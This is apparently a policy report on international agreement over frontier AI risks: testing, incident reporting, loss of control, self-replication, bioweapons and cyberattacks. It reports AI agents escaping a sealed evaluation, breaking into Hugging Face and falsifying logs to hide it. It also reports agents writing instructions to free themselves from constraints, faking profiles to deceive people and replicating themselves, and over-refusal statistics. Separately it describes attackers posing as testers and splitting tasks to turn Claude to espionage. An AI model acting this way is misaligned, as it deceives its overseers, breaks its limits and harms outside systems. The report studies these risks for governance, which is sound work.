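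GCSP considers testing before release the strongest point of agreement. Under the American order, a developer may let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give it to other trusted partners, which may be well before public release. This is voluntary, and Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create compulsory licensing or approval before release. The AI Act puts compulsory duties on developers of the most capable models. For China, GCSP cites the Shanghai laboratory's rule that developers should test for extreme risks before release, and says the standards committee is moving in the same direction.

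These governments agree that someone should test models, but they differ over who should do it, what they should test for and what happens if a model fails. If a company found that its new model was exceptionally good at hacking, American officials could help it choose which banks and power companies should get early access so they could fix their systems. The order does not give the officials the power to stop the release. Their tests would also focus on hacking, so a model that evaded its developer's control or gave expert help with a pathogen might pass.

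Government rules are most specific about catastrophic risks when they cover incident reporting. California requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and events involving loss of control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a reporting window of about 72 hours. GCSP proposes this window as a common standard because aviation, nuclear power and public health already use similar ones. GCSP also says that China's frameworks require rapid reporting of serious incidents. However, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that China's guidelines for AI emergency response mention frontier risks only briefly, so a Chinese company following them would probably know better how to report a system failure than how to report a model that had copied itself to outside servers.

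These reports go to a government's own officials. Waslekar wants countries to keep a shared register of dangerous incidents, which would require much more of them. A company that reports a stolen model to its regulator may lose some business, but a government that reports one to a rival reveals that someone got through its defences.

### Which of these are binding?

Governments often give their fullest lists of risks in documents that companies do not have to follow, such as China's framework. Geopolitechs calls the framework's first edition a "toolbox" and argues that the regulator uses annual updates to keep its influence while avoiding new binding laws. Concordia AI reports that the clause on AI added to China's Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements.

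The EU's code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and a company that doesn't sign the code must show in other ways that it meets its duties under the Act. California's law binds frontier developers directly. South Korea's act is also binding, while India has only issued guidance. Trump's order binds federal agencies, but developers' cooperation is voluntary. Its penalties apply to people who break into computers, under criminal laws that predate the order.

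Of these governments, China may change its position most. Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese officials to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than American officials would. Within four months of publishing the first framework, the standards committee drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are already in force.

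More recent plans deal with AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. In July 2026 China's standards authority began work on a mandatory national standard for the basic safety of agent applications, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from China's national engineering centre for the security of industrial control systems. It also reports that Jiang Yi, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, promised on 31 July to speed up work on an AI law that balances development with safety. If the agent standard requires people to stay in control, China will have binding rules against loss of human control, a danger that Trump's order leaves out.

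## Do states agree that people could lose control of AI systems?

Most governments that discuss AI say people must stay in control of it. The United States and China have said so, and in September 2026 they agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. They have not published a definition of losing control, a list of incidents that would count, or any limit that either would accept to prevent one.

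### From Geneva to Shenzhen

After meeting near San Francisco in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping authorised talks on AI's dangers, which American and Chinese officials held in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls, which limit the chips that China can buy. The only participant the newspaper names is Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department, so this may be a mostly American version of events.

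Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials found American talk of extreme risks abstract because China was mainly putting AI to work in its existing industries and had less interest in building a system that could match people at every task. Remler doubts that China's interest was so low. He says Chinese researchers follow American work closely, and some have complained openly that they lack the computing power to keep up.

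Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covers what people choose to delegate to AI, but not AI systems that escape human control. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks with China, but found it uninterested.

By May 2026, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had caused alarm in both Washington and Beijing. Just before Donald Trump flew to Beijing, an American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for AI emergencies, though its form was not yet settled. Trump and Xi agreed on that trip to begin talks on AI safety.

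The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* reports that in September Trump called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" and the Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of "fearmongering". Scott Kennedy, who studies the Chinese economy at a Washington think tank, thought the two sides were very unlikely to hold a dialogue meeting before Xi arrived. Officials did discuss AI during trade consultations a few days before the summit, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive.

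After the summit both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also promised that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Chinese officials called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a label for AI in general, so an American official may use the term for an ordinary chatbot, while many researchers use it only for systems that surpass people at everything.

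The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue with China to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Six days later the US government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

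Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. During the same visit, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he acknowledged that the technology had "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also said that he and Xi both thought minimal safeguards were a good thing, but when a reporter asked what these would be, he answered that they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech outlet iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent later said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military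 decisions, but no written statement records this.

Trump can consistently reject rules set by an international body and accept a private understanding with Xi, because either president could drop the understanding. But an understanding with no agreed terms gives their officials very little to carry out, and nothing made public in the days after Shenzhen appears to have supplied those terms. The two presidents should next meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to the Russian report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (Argumenty i Fakty, 2026).

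### The incidents of 2026

The danger was hypothetical at Geneva, but by the time Trump and Xi met in Washington there was a well-documented example. In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a stronger unreleased one in an environment that should have been sealed off from the internet. According to TMTPost's *AI入侵危机的安全深思*, a Chinese account, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately set up an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Nearly 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs, which hid what they had done. OpenAI did not know that its agents had got out until Hugging Face told it.

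The agents were taking a hacking test at the time. METR investigated and concluded that they seemed to attack mainly to work out how the test was scored. Even without being given a hostile aim, a system that pursues a good score by any means it can find may break into someone else's computers, and it may do so more often as it gets better at finding such means.

Anthropic then disclosed that its agents had set up fake profiles to deceive people. In mid-September OpenAI reported six more incidents, in which agents hid their tracks, falsified data or wrote instructions meant to free themselves from constraints. According to VOA, Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is not part of the channel between Washington and Beijing. If an American company's agent enters another Australian system, the country's officials will have to rely on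 the company to notice and tell them, or find the intrusion themselves.

Whether any of this counts as loss of control depends on how strictly the term is defined. If control must be hard or impossible to regain, the July break-in does not qualify, because OpenAI contained its agents once it knew about them. Under a looser definition, OpenAI lost control for several days, when its engineers could have stopped the agents but did not know they needed to.

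An official Chinese research institute has reached much the same view. Hu Naying, who helps run AI safety work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, wrote in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) that the incidents do not prove that AI is generally out of control, let alone conscious. She notes that some of the tests were run with the safeguards in public products switched off. But when her institute ran its own tests to reproduce the behaviour, under certain conditions some leading models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems. She writes that telling a model not to use the internet is no substitute for cutting it off from the network.

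Her article is better evidence of a shared concern than most of the diplomatic statements because her institute looked for the problem instead of repeating a foreign account of it. But it is one expert's commentary in a state newspaper, and the Chinese government has not adopted its view.

The incidents also made the danger harder to discuss without blame. All the companies in these cases are American, partly because of where the most capable models are and partly because of which companies disclose their failures. In 2024 the United States was asking China to take a shared problem seriously, but by late 2026 Chinese diplomats could reply that the problem had come from California and that the United States was driving the most dangerous advances.

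### AI that copies itself

To replicate autonomously, an AI system would have to break into another computer, copy its own weights, and keep the copies running while people tried to remove them. Scientists in Britain and China have tested these steps, and their results differ less than they appear to.

*RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested five leading models on skills an AI would need to replicate itself: obtaining money and computers, extracting weights, installing copies and keeping them running. It used 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model had a better than even chance of completing a task at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families, but in only nine when tested on the hardest versions. Models could rent servers and write self-spreading programs, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and cloud companies run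 and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of replicating by itself. In December 2025 the institute reported that two newer models succeeded in more than 60% of its replication tests, but said they would be unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world.

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), by Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes a much bolder claim. The researchers gave two openly available models, one from Meta and one from the Chinese company Alibaba, tools for running commands on a computer and told them to replicate. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in half of the trials and Alibaba's in nine out of ten. But the weights were already on the machine, and nobody was trying to stop the models. The experiment shows that the final step of replication,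 copying a large file and starting a program, is easy for a model that can write code and has access to everything it needs. The British tests measure how hard it is to get that access.

Another Chinese laboratory, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, was more cautious. It uses a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable danger. In July 2025 it reported that most of the models it had tested for self-replication stayed below the yellow line, some reasoning models crossed it, and none reached the red line.

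Scientists from rival countries have gone further on AI self-replication than their governments. In Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Yoshua Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The rule is clear, because a regulator could ask whether a person approved a particular copy, and it is much narrower than a ban on powerful models.

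At the Seoul summit two months later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union named autonomous replication without human approval as one way AI might evade oversight. The United States signed the statement but China did not. None of the rules compared earlier separately bans replication, and no government seems to have turned the Beijing scientists' sentence into law.

States may find it difficult to renounce AI systems that spread on their own and cannot be recalled, even though it is hard to see who would want one, because the skills involved are useful. A company wants agents that can rent servers, install software and recover from failures, and an intelligence service might want programs that do all of this on an enemy's network. A rule would have to ban the combination of skills that lets a system spread beyond recall while still allowing each skill on its own.

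### Control by whom?

Western researchers who fear loss of control usually have in mind a system that pursues aims nobody gave it and resists correction. The ordinary Chinese word for control is close to this idea. Scholars at Tsinghua CISS define it as keeping something within bounds, which requires knowing accurately what it is doing and having the means to correct it. Hu's preferred term for the 2026 incidents, "overstepping", follows from that definition, because an agent oversteps when it does something its task did not authorise. Neither the Tsinghua definition nor Hu's term depends on whether the system has its own intentions.

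Xi's sentence in Shenzhen also repeated an existing Chinese position. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) had called for AI to always remain under human control and for equal emphasis on development and security. Chinese diplomats in Geneva dismissed runaway AI less than a year after their government had endorsed human control, the principle meant to prevent it. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, sees a change since then. He says that Xi mentioned technological loss of control as a risk in a prominent speech in July 2026, that the phrase is appearing more often in official documents, and that Beijing is watching American incidents closely.

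The strongest Chinese warning about AI in 2026 seems at first to support him. On 13 September, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an article on AI's dangers in the internet regulator's magazine. The Los Angeles Times reported it as a warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and an American official told the paper that it reflected private thinking inside Xi's government.

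Chen's six risks do not bear this reading out. As Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, a Singaporean report, lists them, they are:

- threats to political security
- more powerful cyberattacks
- espionage and leaks
- unequal technological development
- strain on the way the state governs society
- changes in warfare

Chen includes the threat to the Party in his first risk, where "hostile forces" use forged recordings, AI-written posts and automated accounts to spread political rumours. Cowhig (2026), who translated the article, explains the worry as machine-made opinion that sounds human and is cheap enough for an opponent to produce on an industrial scale. Chen comes closest to loss of control in his fifth risk, which mentions opaque algorithms and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible, but he treats these as administrative problems and does not describe a system escaping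 human control.

Chen and the Western researchers therefore fear different things. If a foreign intelligence agency told a perfectly obedient model to write a million posts against the Party, Chen would see his first risk coming true, but a researcher worried about loss of control would see nothing wrong with the model. The same researcher would be alarmed by a model in a Chinese factory that ignored commands to shut down, but Chen's list would hardly cover this if the model never touched on politics.

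Other readers of the article saw the same emphasis. Chen views risk mainly through political control, technological sovereignty and foreign threats, according to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*. According to World Journal's Chinese-language report *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thinks Beijing approaches AI safety as a contest and was signalling before the summit that it would not trade political security for an international agreement. But Chen is a spy chief, whose job is to look for foreign enemies. An engineer at Hu's institute would naturally list different risks, and both could be sincere.

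China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wants a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, stronger security reviews and faster progress on laws that cover AI from research to use. Officials who built such a platform to find foreign propaganda could also use it to find agents that exceed their permissions, if they were instructed to do so.

Xi's phrase "human control" also does not specify which humans should have it, so AI that perfectly obeyed a single leader would satisfy the phrase. Chen's account of who should have control begins with the Party's overall leadership. Trump wrote in September that the only protection anyone needed from runaway AI was a strong and smart president. Each of them can endorse human control while meaning that he, or the organisation he serves, should have it.

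### What the incident channel can do

The channel is the one result of these talks that could change what governments do, but it is limited so far. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, it is an open line between Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng, with no standing technical body behind it. Bessent and He already manage the trade relationship, so they can reach each other easily, but neither could judge without technical help whether a strange pattern in server logs was a software fault or a swarm of AI agents.

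Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would also each have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. He said the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff to do so. The first requirement is a large one, because Trump's June order leaves developers' cooperation voluntary and China's emergency guidelines barely mention frontier risks.

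The order matters because a hotline can only pass on what a government already knows. If the channel had existed during the July break-in, Bessent would have had nothing to report over it, because OpenAI itself did not know what its agents were doing.

There is also no public threshold for a warning, and specialists expect different ones. Triolo expects a warning when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would have required a call to Beijing under Triolo's test, but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold would lead to frequent calls that expose each side's failures, while a high one would delay the first call until the damage was done.

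These gaps could narrow with time, since the channel was two months old at Shenzhen. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about how each country sees the risks is a realistic first goal. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, is less hopeful. He thinks the September results may already be near the most the relationship allows, because China is still close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

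Sullivan says that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability as a "trap", which is a deeper reason for doubt. Their suspicion is understandable from Beijing's position, because the United States led in AI and was proposing restraint while refusing to sell China its best chips. Chen listed such controls, imposed in the name of national security, as a danger in themselves. The restrictions of 16 November are unlikely to have changed his mind.

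American officials are suspicious too, and some doubt that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. The Los Angeles Times raises the possibility that Beijing will claim to be behind to win concessions, and reports that Washington now believes the agreement on China's entry to the World Trade Organization disadvantaged American companies. Remler says the Party would certainly dislike an AI it could not control, but that it is a huge leap to conclude that it would want a negotiated solution, particularly while it believes it is behind. Beijing could fully share the fear of losing control and still decide to deal with the problem domestically.

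The two suspicions together may explain why the governments settled on a telephone line, which restricts neither side's research, needs no inspectors and leaves the American lead intact. This fits the idea that rivals agree most easily on remedies that weaken neither of them. Kennedy's simpler explanation is that having few guardrails probably suits both Trump and Xi.

Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods could help to tell these explanations apart. Hu has also called for shared experience and joint evaluations, so experts on both sides want something similar. Comparing tests for whether an agent stays within its permissions would also reveal fewer secrets than comparing tests for hacking or weapons. If mutual suspicion is the main obstacle, this exchange should be among the first things to succeed. If the two leaders are content with things as they are, officials will meet, describe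 their domestic rules to each other and leave the threshold for another summit.

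## Do states agree that AI must not help make biological or chemical weapons?

Governments agree more about the danger of AI helping to make biological or chemical weapons than about any other AI risk. Nearly all of them had banned these weapons by treaty before AI could help anyone make one, and none defends terrorists' efforts to obtain pathogens. Governments also agree in their public statements about AI's role in this danger, and a few have domestic rules about it. But no treaty covers AI models specifically, and rival governments have not agreed to test models together or to tell each other who has tried to misuse them.

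### Why agreement comes easily here

The Biological Weapons Convention binds 189 states (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*), and the Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members (TASS, *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*). In 2004 the UN Security Council, with the United States, China and Russia voting in favor, required every state to outlaw the making of such weapons by non-state actors. A government that condemns AI-assisted bioweapons is therefore not committing itself to a new principle.

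The fear is also not directed at any government. GCSP describes it as a terrorist or rogue actor designing a new pathogen with a model's help, and says that almost no government disagrees. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors to Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, compares this to the consensus that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. He argues that China and the United States can cooperate here because they only have to keep the most dangerous abilities away from third parties, without limiting their own AI development.

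A contagious pathogen would also threaten whoever released it. Lewis (2026) argues in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, that they are as likely to infect the attacker as the target, and that AI changes none of this. He goes too far in saying that nobody has used one outside a salad bar and a subway car, since the Japanese army spread plague in Chinese cities in the 1940s and someone mailed anthrax to American offices in 2001. Still, the risk of infecting its own side gives a government good reason to hold back, though it would not deter a group that wanted to kill as many people as possible and did not expect to survive.

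Shared exposure explains agreement on chemical weapons less well. A nerve agent does not spread from city to city, so an army can use it without endangering civilians on its own side, as Syria's government did in its civil war. This agreement has to rest more on the treaty and on revulsion at the weapons.

### How much help can AI give?

The best public evidence on uplift comes from a randomised laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with a list of goals but no instructions. About half could search the internet but not use AI. The rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen out dangerous requests. The main measure was how many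 people completed three core steps, the last of which was producing a virus of a kind commonly used in research. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) succeeded.

With so few successes, the trial could have missed anything but a large effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a gap just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and people in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

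Written tests had suggested a much greater danger. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. Hong and colleagues conclude that such scores do not translate directly into success in the laboratory, where a novice has to handle cells and notice when something has gone wrong.

In its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google judged that the model might lower barriers at several stages for people with few resources, but that it fell short of the company's threshold, which is significant help that substantially increases such a person's ability to cause mass casualties. Google had experts assess the model's open-ended answers on biological, radiological and nuclear questions, but not on chemical ones.

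These models are now more than a year old. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* reports that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American policymakers, wrote in 2026 that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen. This was the commission's assessment, not an experimental result, and the commission urges more investment in biodefence. Governments did not need firm evidence to condemn the danger, but they would need it to decide how many legitimate biologists to inconvenience in reducing it. They are much less likely to agree on how many.

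### A treaty without inspectors

Prior points out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no independent body to check whether its members obey it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors have verified the destruction of declared stockpiles. Biology is harder to inspect because the equipment has many peaceful uses. According to Lewis, officials once considered restricting breweries because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons.

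In September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". The United States had opposed verification machinery for the convention for more than two decades. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised other members to spend less time on the proposal's details and to use the political opening. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* is more sceptical of the speech.

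AI could plausibly help to search scientific papers, equipment sales and satellite images for signs of a hidden programme, but inspectors would still have to get into the building. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons production, a case that Lewis cites as an extreme example of the difficulty. Faster analysis of the same evidence would not have shown what was going on inside. It would also be hard to build a system that "everyone can trust". If an American system flagged a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would probably question the system's reliability before it questioned the laboratory's work.

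Members of the convention are discussing verification anyway, in a working group that must report to a review conference in 2027. After its August 2026 session, the group had five negotiating days left, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had made progress on a body to review new science and technology, but remained deeply divided over transfer controls. Some prioritized access to materials, technology and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others defended each state's right to refuse transfers that might contribute to weapons. If an AI model that can troubleshoot experiments counts as "expertise", the dispute will extend to AI. Poorer countries could then fear that rules against bioweapons would also keep their vaccine researchers from using the best models.

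### Washington, Beijing and the third party

Scott Bessent's remarks of May 2026 are the clearest sign that the United States and China want to act together on non-state actors. He promised a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He did not mention biology. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that the immediate worry was Anthropic's Mythos model, which officials feared criminals or terrorists could use against banks. Such a protocol could also cover pathogens, but the remarks are better evidence of a shared fear of hackers than of agreement about biological weapons.

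Bessent also said that the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead, and that his government would put "US best practices, US values" into the rules and then roll them out to the world. A Chinese official would probably struggle to present that at home as a joint protocol. On the American side, Lewis thinks that China might negotiate to slow American progress, and recalls that in talks on conventional arms China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones.

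American and Chinese experts have proposed more detailed forms of cooperation in essays on non-state actors, written for a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Kyle Chan proposes common guidelines on what models may tell users about cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. He warns that without them there could be "safety arbitrage", in which people refused help by one country's models try the other's. He also wants the two governments to exchange information on people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their prompts. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor, broadly agrees, provided that safety measures do not hold back legitimate development or widen the gap between rich and poor countries. He suggests starting small, with each country separately adopting guardrails for answers about chemistry and biology.

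Qi's first step requires very little trust, since each government would regulate only its own companies. Chan's exchange of information requires much more, because a list of prompts that had produced dangerous answers would be useful to a terrorist and would also show the other government which weaknesses a company had failed to fix.

### Accusations against states

States agree less about one another's conduct than about the threat from terrorists. In November 2026 British officials told the OPCW's annual conference that Russia was the gravest threat to the chemical weapons treaty, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. They accused Russia of using a Novichok nerve agent in Britain in 2018, poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine,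 which the treaty forbids. Russia denies breaking the treaty. The British also raised allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan, and warned that AI could change the nature and prevalence of the chemical weapons threat.

Lewis writes that Russia in particular has assembled stockpiles of biological weapons. Charges about biological weapons are harder to settle because no inspectorate exists to investigate them. Governments can avoid the subject of state programmes by treating the AI problem as one of non-state actors only. But a state with a secret programme could use the same models to speed up its work, and agreement that terrorists must not have AI's help does not cover that use.

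The accusations could also hinder cooperation against terrorists. Suppose an American company noticed a user in Russia asking suspicious questions about a toxin. If American officials believed that Russia ran a toxin programme, they would not know whether the user worked for it, and so might hesitate to alert the Russian police.

### Open models and refusals

Bessent wants to keep advanced models from non-state actors, which is hardest when developers publish the weights. Anyone can then run the model without the developer monitoring it and retrain it to answer questions it used to refuse. Yet Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that he wanted more open models, so that a few large laboratories could not capture regulation and stifle competition. Chinese officials also support companies that release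 open models while warning about the models' misuse.

Some Americans see the problem as mainly Chinese. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call China's open models riskier than American ones. They cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused requests for help making bioweapons less reliably than American models did. One model is weak evidence about a whole country's industry, and they include no response from Moonshot. They recommend that the two countries cooperate, including by exchanging methods for testing models in this area.

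In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues made a broader comparison of 19 models. They gave each model sets of protein-design tasks that were identical except for the target, which ranged from a harmless human protein to a toxin or a protein from a dangerous pathogen. They also included 15 requests that any model should refuse. The table shows selected results from *RefusalBench*, which is published by the researchers' company, Applied Scientific Intelligence. The last column is calculated from the company's scores.

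| Model | Developer's country | Harmless requests refused | Clearly dangerous requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | United States | 77% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | United States | 3% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | China | 0% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | United States | 4% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 0% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 | United States | 0% | 1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 0% | 1% |

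Chinese and American models are among both those that refuse most often and those that refuse least. Kimi K2.6, the successor to the model that MacCarthy and Schonander criticise, refused every clearly dangerous request, but it also refused nearly everything else. Weidener and colleagues found that a developer's jurisdiction did not predict how often its models refused, though they tested only six Asian models and one European one, so they could have missed a moderate difference. They also consider needless refusals an obstacle to research. They have some reason to, because a protein that binds to a toxin may be the start of an antidote.

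Judging by the results, an American whom Grok refused would not need a Chinese model, because Llama, from the American company Meta, would probably answer. A joint guideline to prevent safety arbitrage would therefore oblige Washington to regulate its own companies as well as criticize China's. It would have less effect on models that people had already downloaded and altered.

States might agree more easily on a check that doesn't involve AI. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor to the Brookings essays, suggests screening people who want to use advanced tools for making DNA and RNA. Someone whose AI model had answered every question might still need to order genetic material, and the supplier could ask who they were and why they wanted it. The check would work whichever country's model the customer had used, and it would give neither country's AI industry an advantage. Suppliers in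 most countries would have to take part, though, or a customer turned away by one could order from another.

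## Can states that hack each other agree on AI-driven cyberattacks?

Rival states agree that criminals should not use AI to break into computers, and they have begun to discuss AI agents that do so on their own. They agree much less about hacking by governments. Nearly every large power spies through computer networks, and the UN's rules on how states should behave in cyberspace are voluntary. More capable AI has made governments more anxious about hacking, but none has given up its own hacking in response.

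### Criminals, runaway agents and governments

Governments have agreed most on fighting cybercrime. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention against it, which Russia had first proposed, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. Countries that join must outlaw offences such as unauthorised access, whatever tools the criminal uses, and help one another collect electronic evidence. They share an interest in doing so. MacCarthy and Schonander, for example, cite an argument that a cyberattack that stopped much of China's manufacturing would have global effects similar to the COVID pandemic's.

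Governments cooperate less reliably when they have to arrest someone. In January 2022, Russia's security service detained members of REvil, a gang that locked companies' files and demanded ransoms, and said it did so at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later, and the cooperation soon stopped. A government has little reason to pursue a gang that attacks only its enemies.

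Governments have so far agreed mainly to talk about AI agents that attack by themselves. The break-in at Hugging Face gave Washington and Beijing a concrete case, and they have since announced an incident channel. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, speaking to VOA, distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. Officials may struggle to tell them apart. If an agent shut down a power company, the company's engineers might find much the same traces whether the agent had escaped from a laboratory or followed an order. The government responsible could also call a deliberate attack an accident.

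Governments discuss hacking by states in general terms. In July 2025 a UN working group open to all member states adopted its final report by consensus. In the report, published as the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), governments expressed concern about the malicious use of technology by "State and non-state actors" and recalled that a number of states were developing technological capabilities for military purposes. They did not blame any particular state. Agreement usually ends when one government accuses another by name.

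### The campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude, Anthropic's model, that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own.

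In a typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The company confirmed only a handful of break-ins. The operators had to check everything Claude told them, because it claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery.

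Outsiders have to take Anthropic's attribution largely on trust. The company had "high confidence" in it but did not disclose how it identified the hackers or name the 30 targets, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thought the case showed that hackers could now hand large parts of their work to AI, though people still directed the key steps.

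China rejected the charge the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian called such accusations groundless and said China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). In March, American prosecutors had charged 12 Chinese nationals, two of them officials, over attacks that included a breach of the US Treasury. Lin had responded by calling the United States the world's number one "hacking empire" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Indictment on 12 Chinese Nationals*, 2025).

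Chinese officials have made similar accusations. Fortune (2025) reported that in October China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of using 42 kinds of "special cyberattack weapons" to attack the centre that keeps China's official time. The ministry said that damage there could have disrupted communications, finance and power supplies. It said it had evidence but did not include any in its post. Beijing can therefore endorse almost any general condemnation of hacking, since it does not accept that the condemnation applies to China.

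### How Mythos changed official thinking

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners. The company claimed the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The same day, Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of large banks to make sure they were preparing, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

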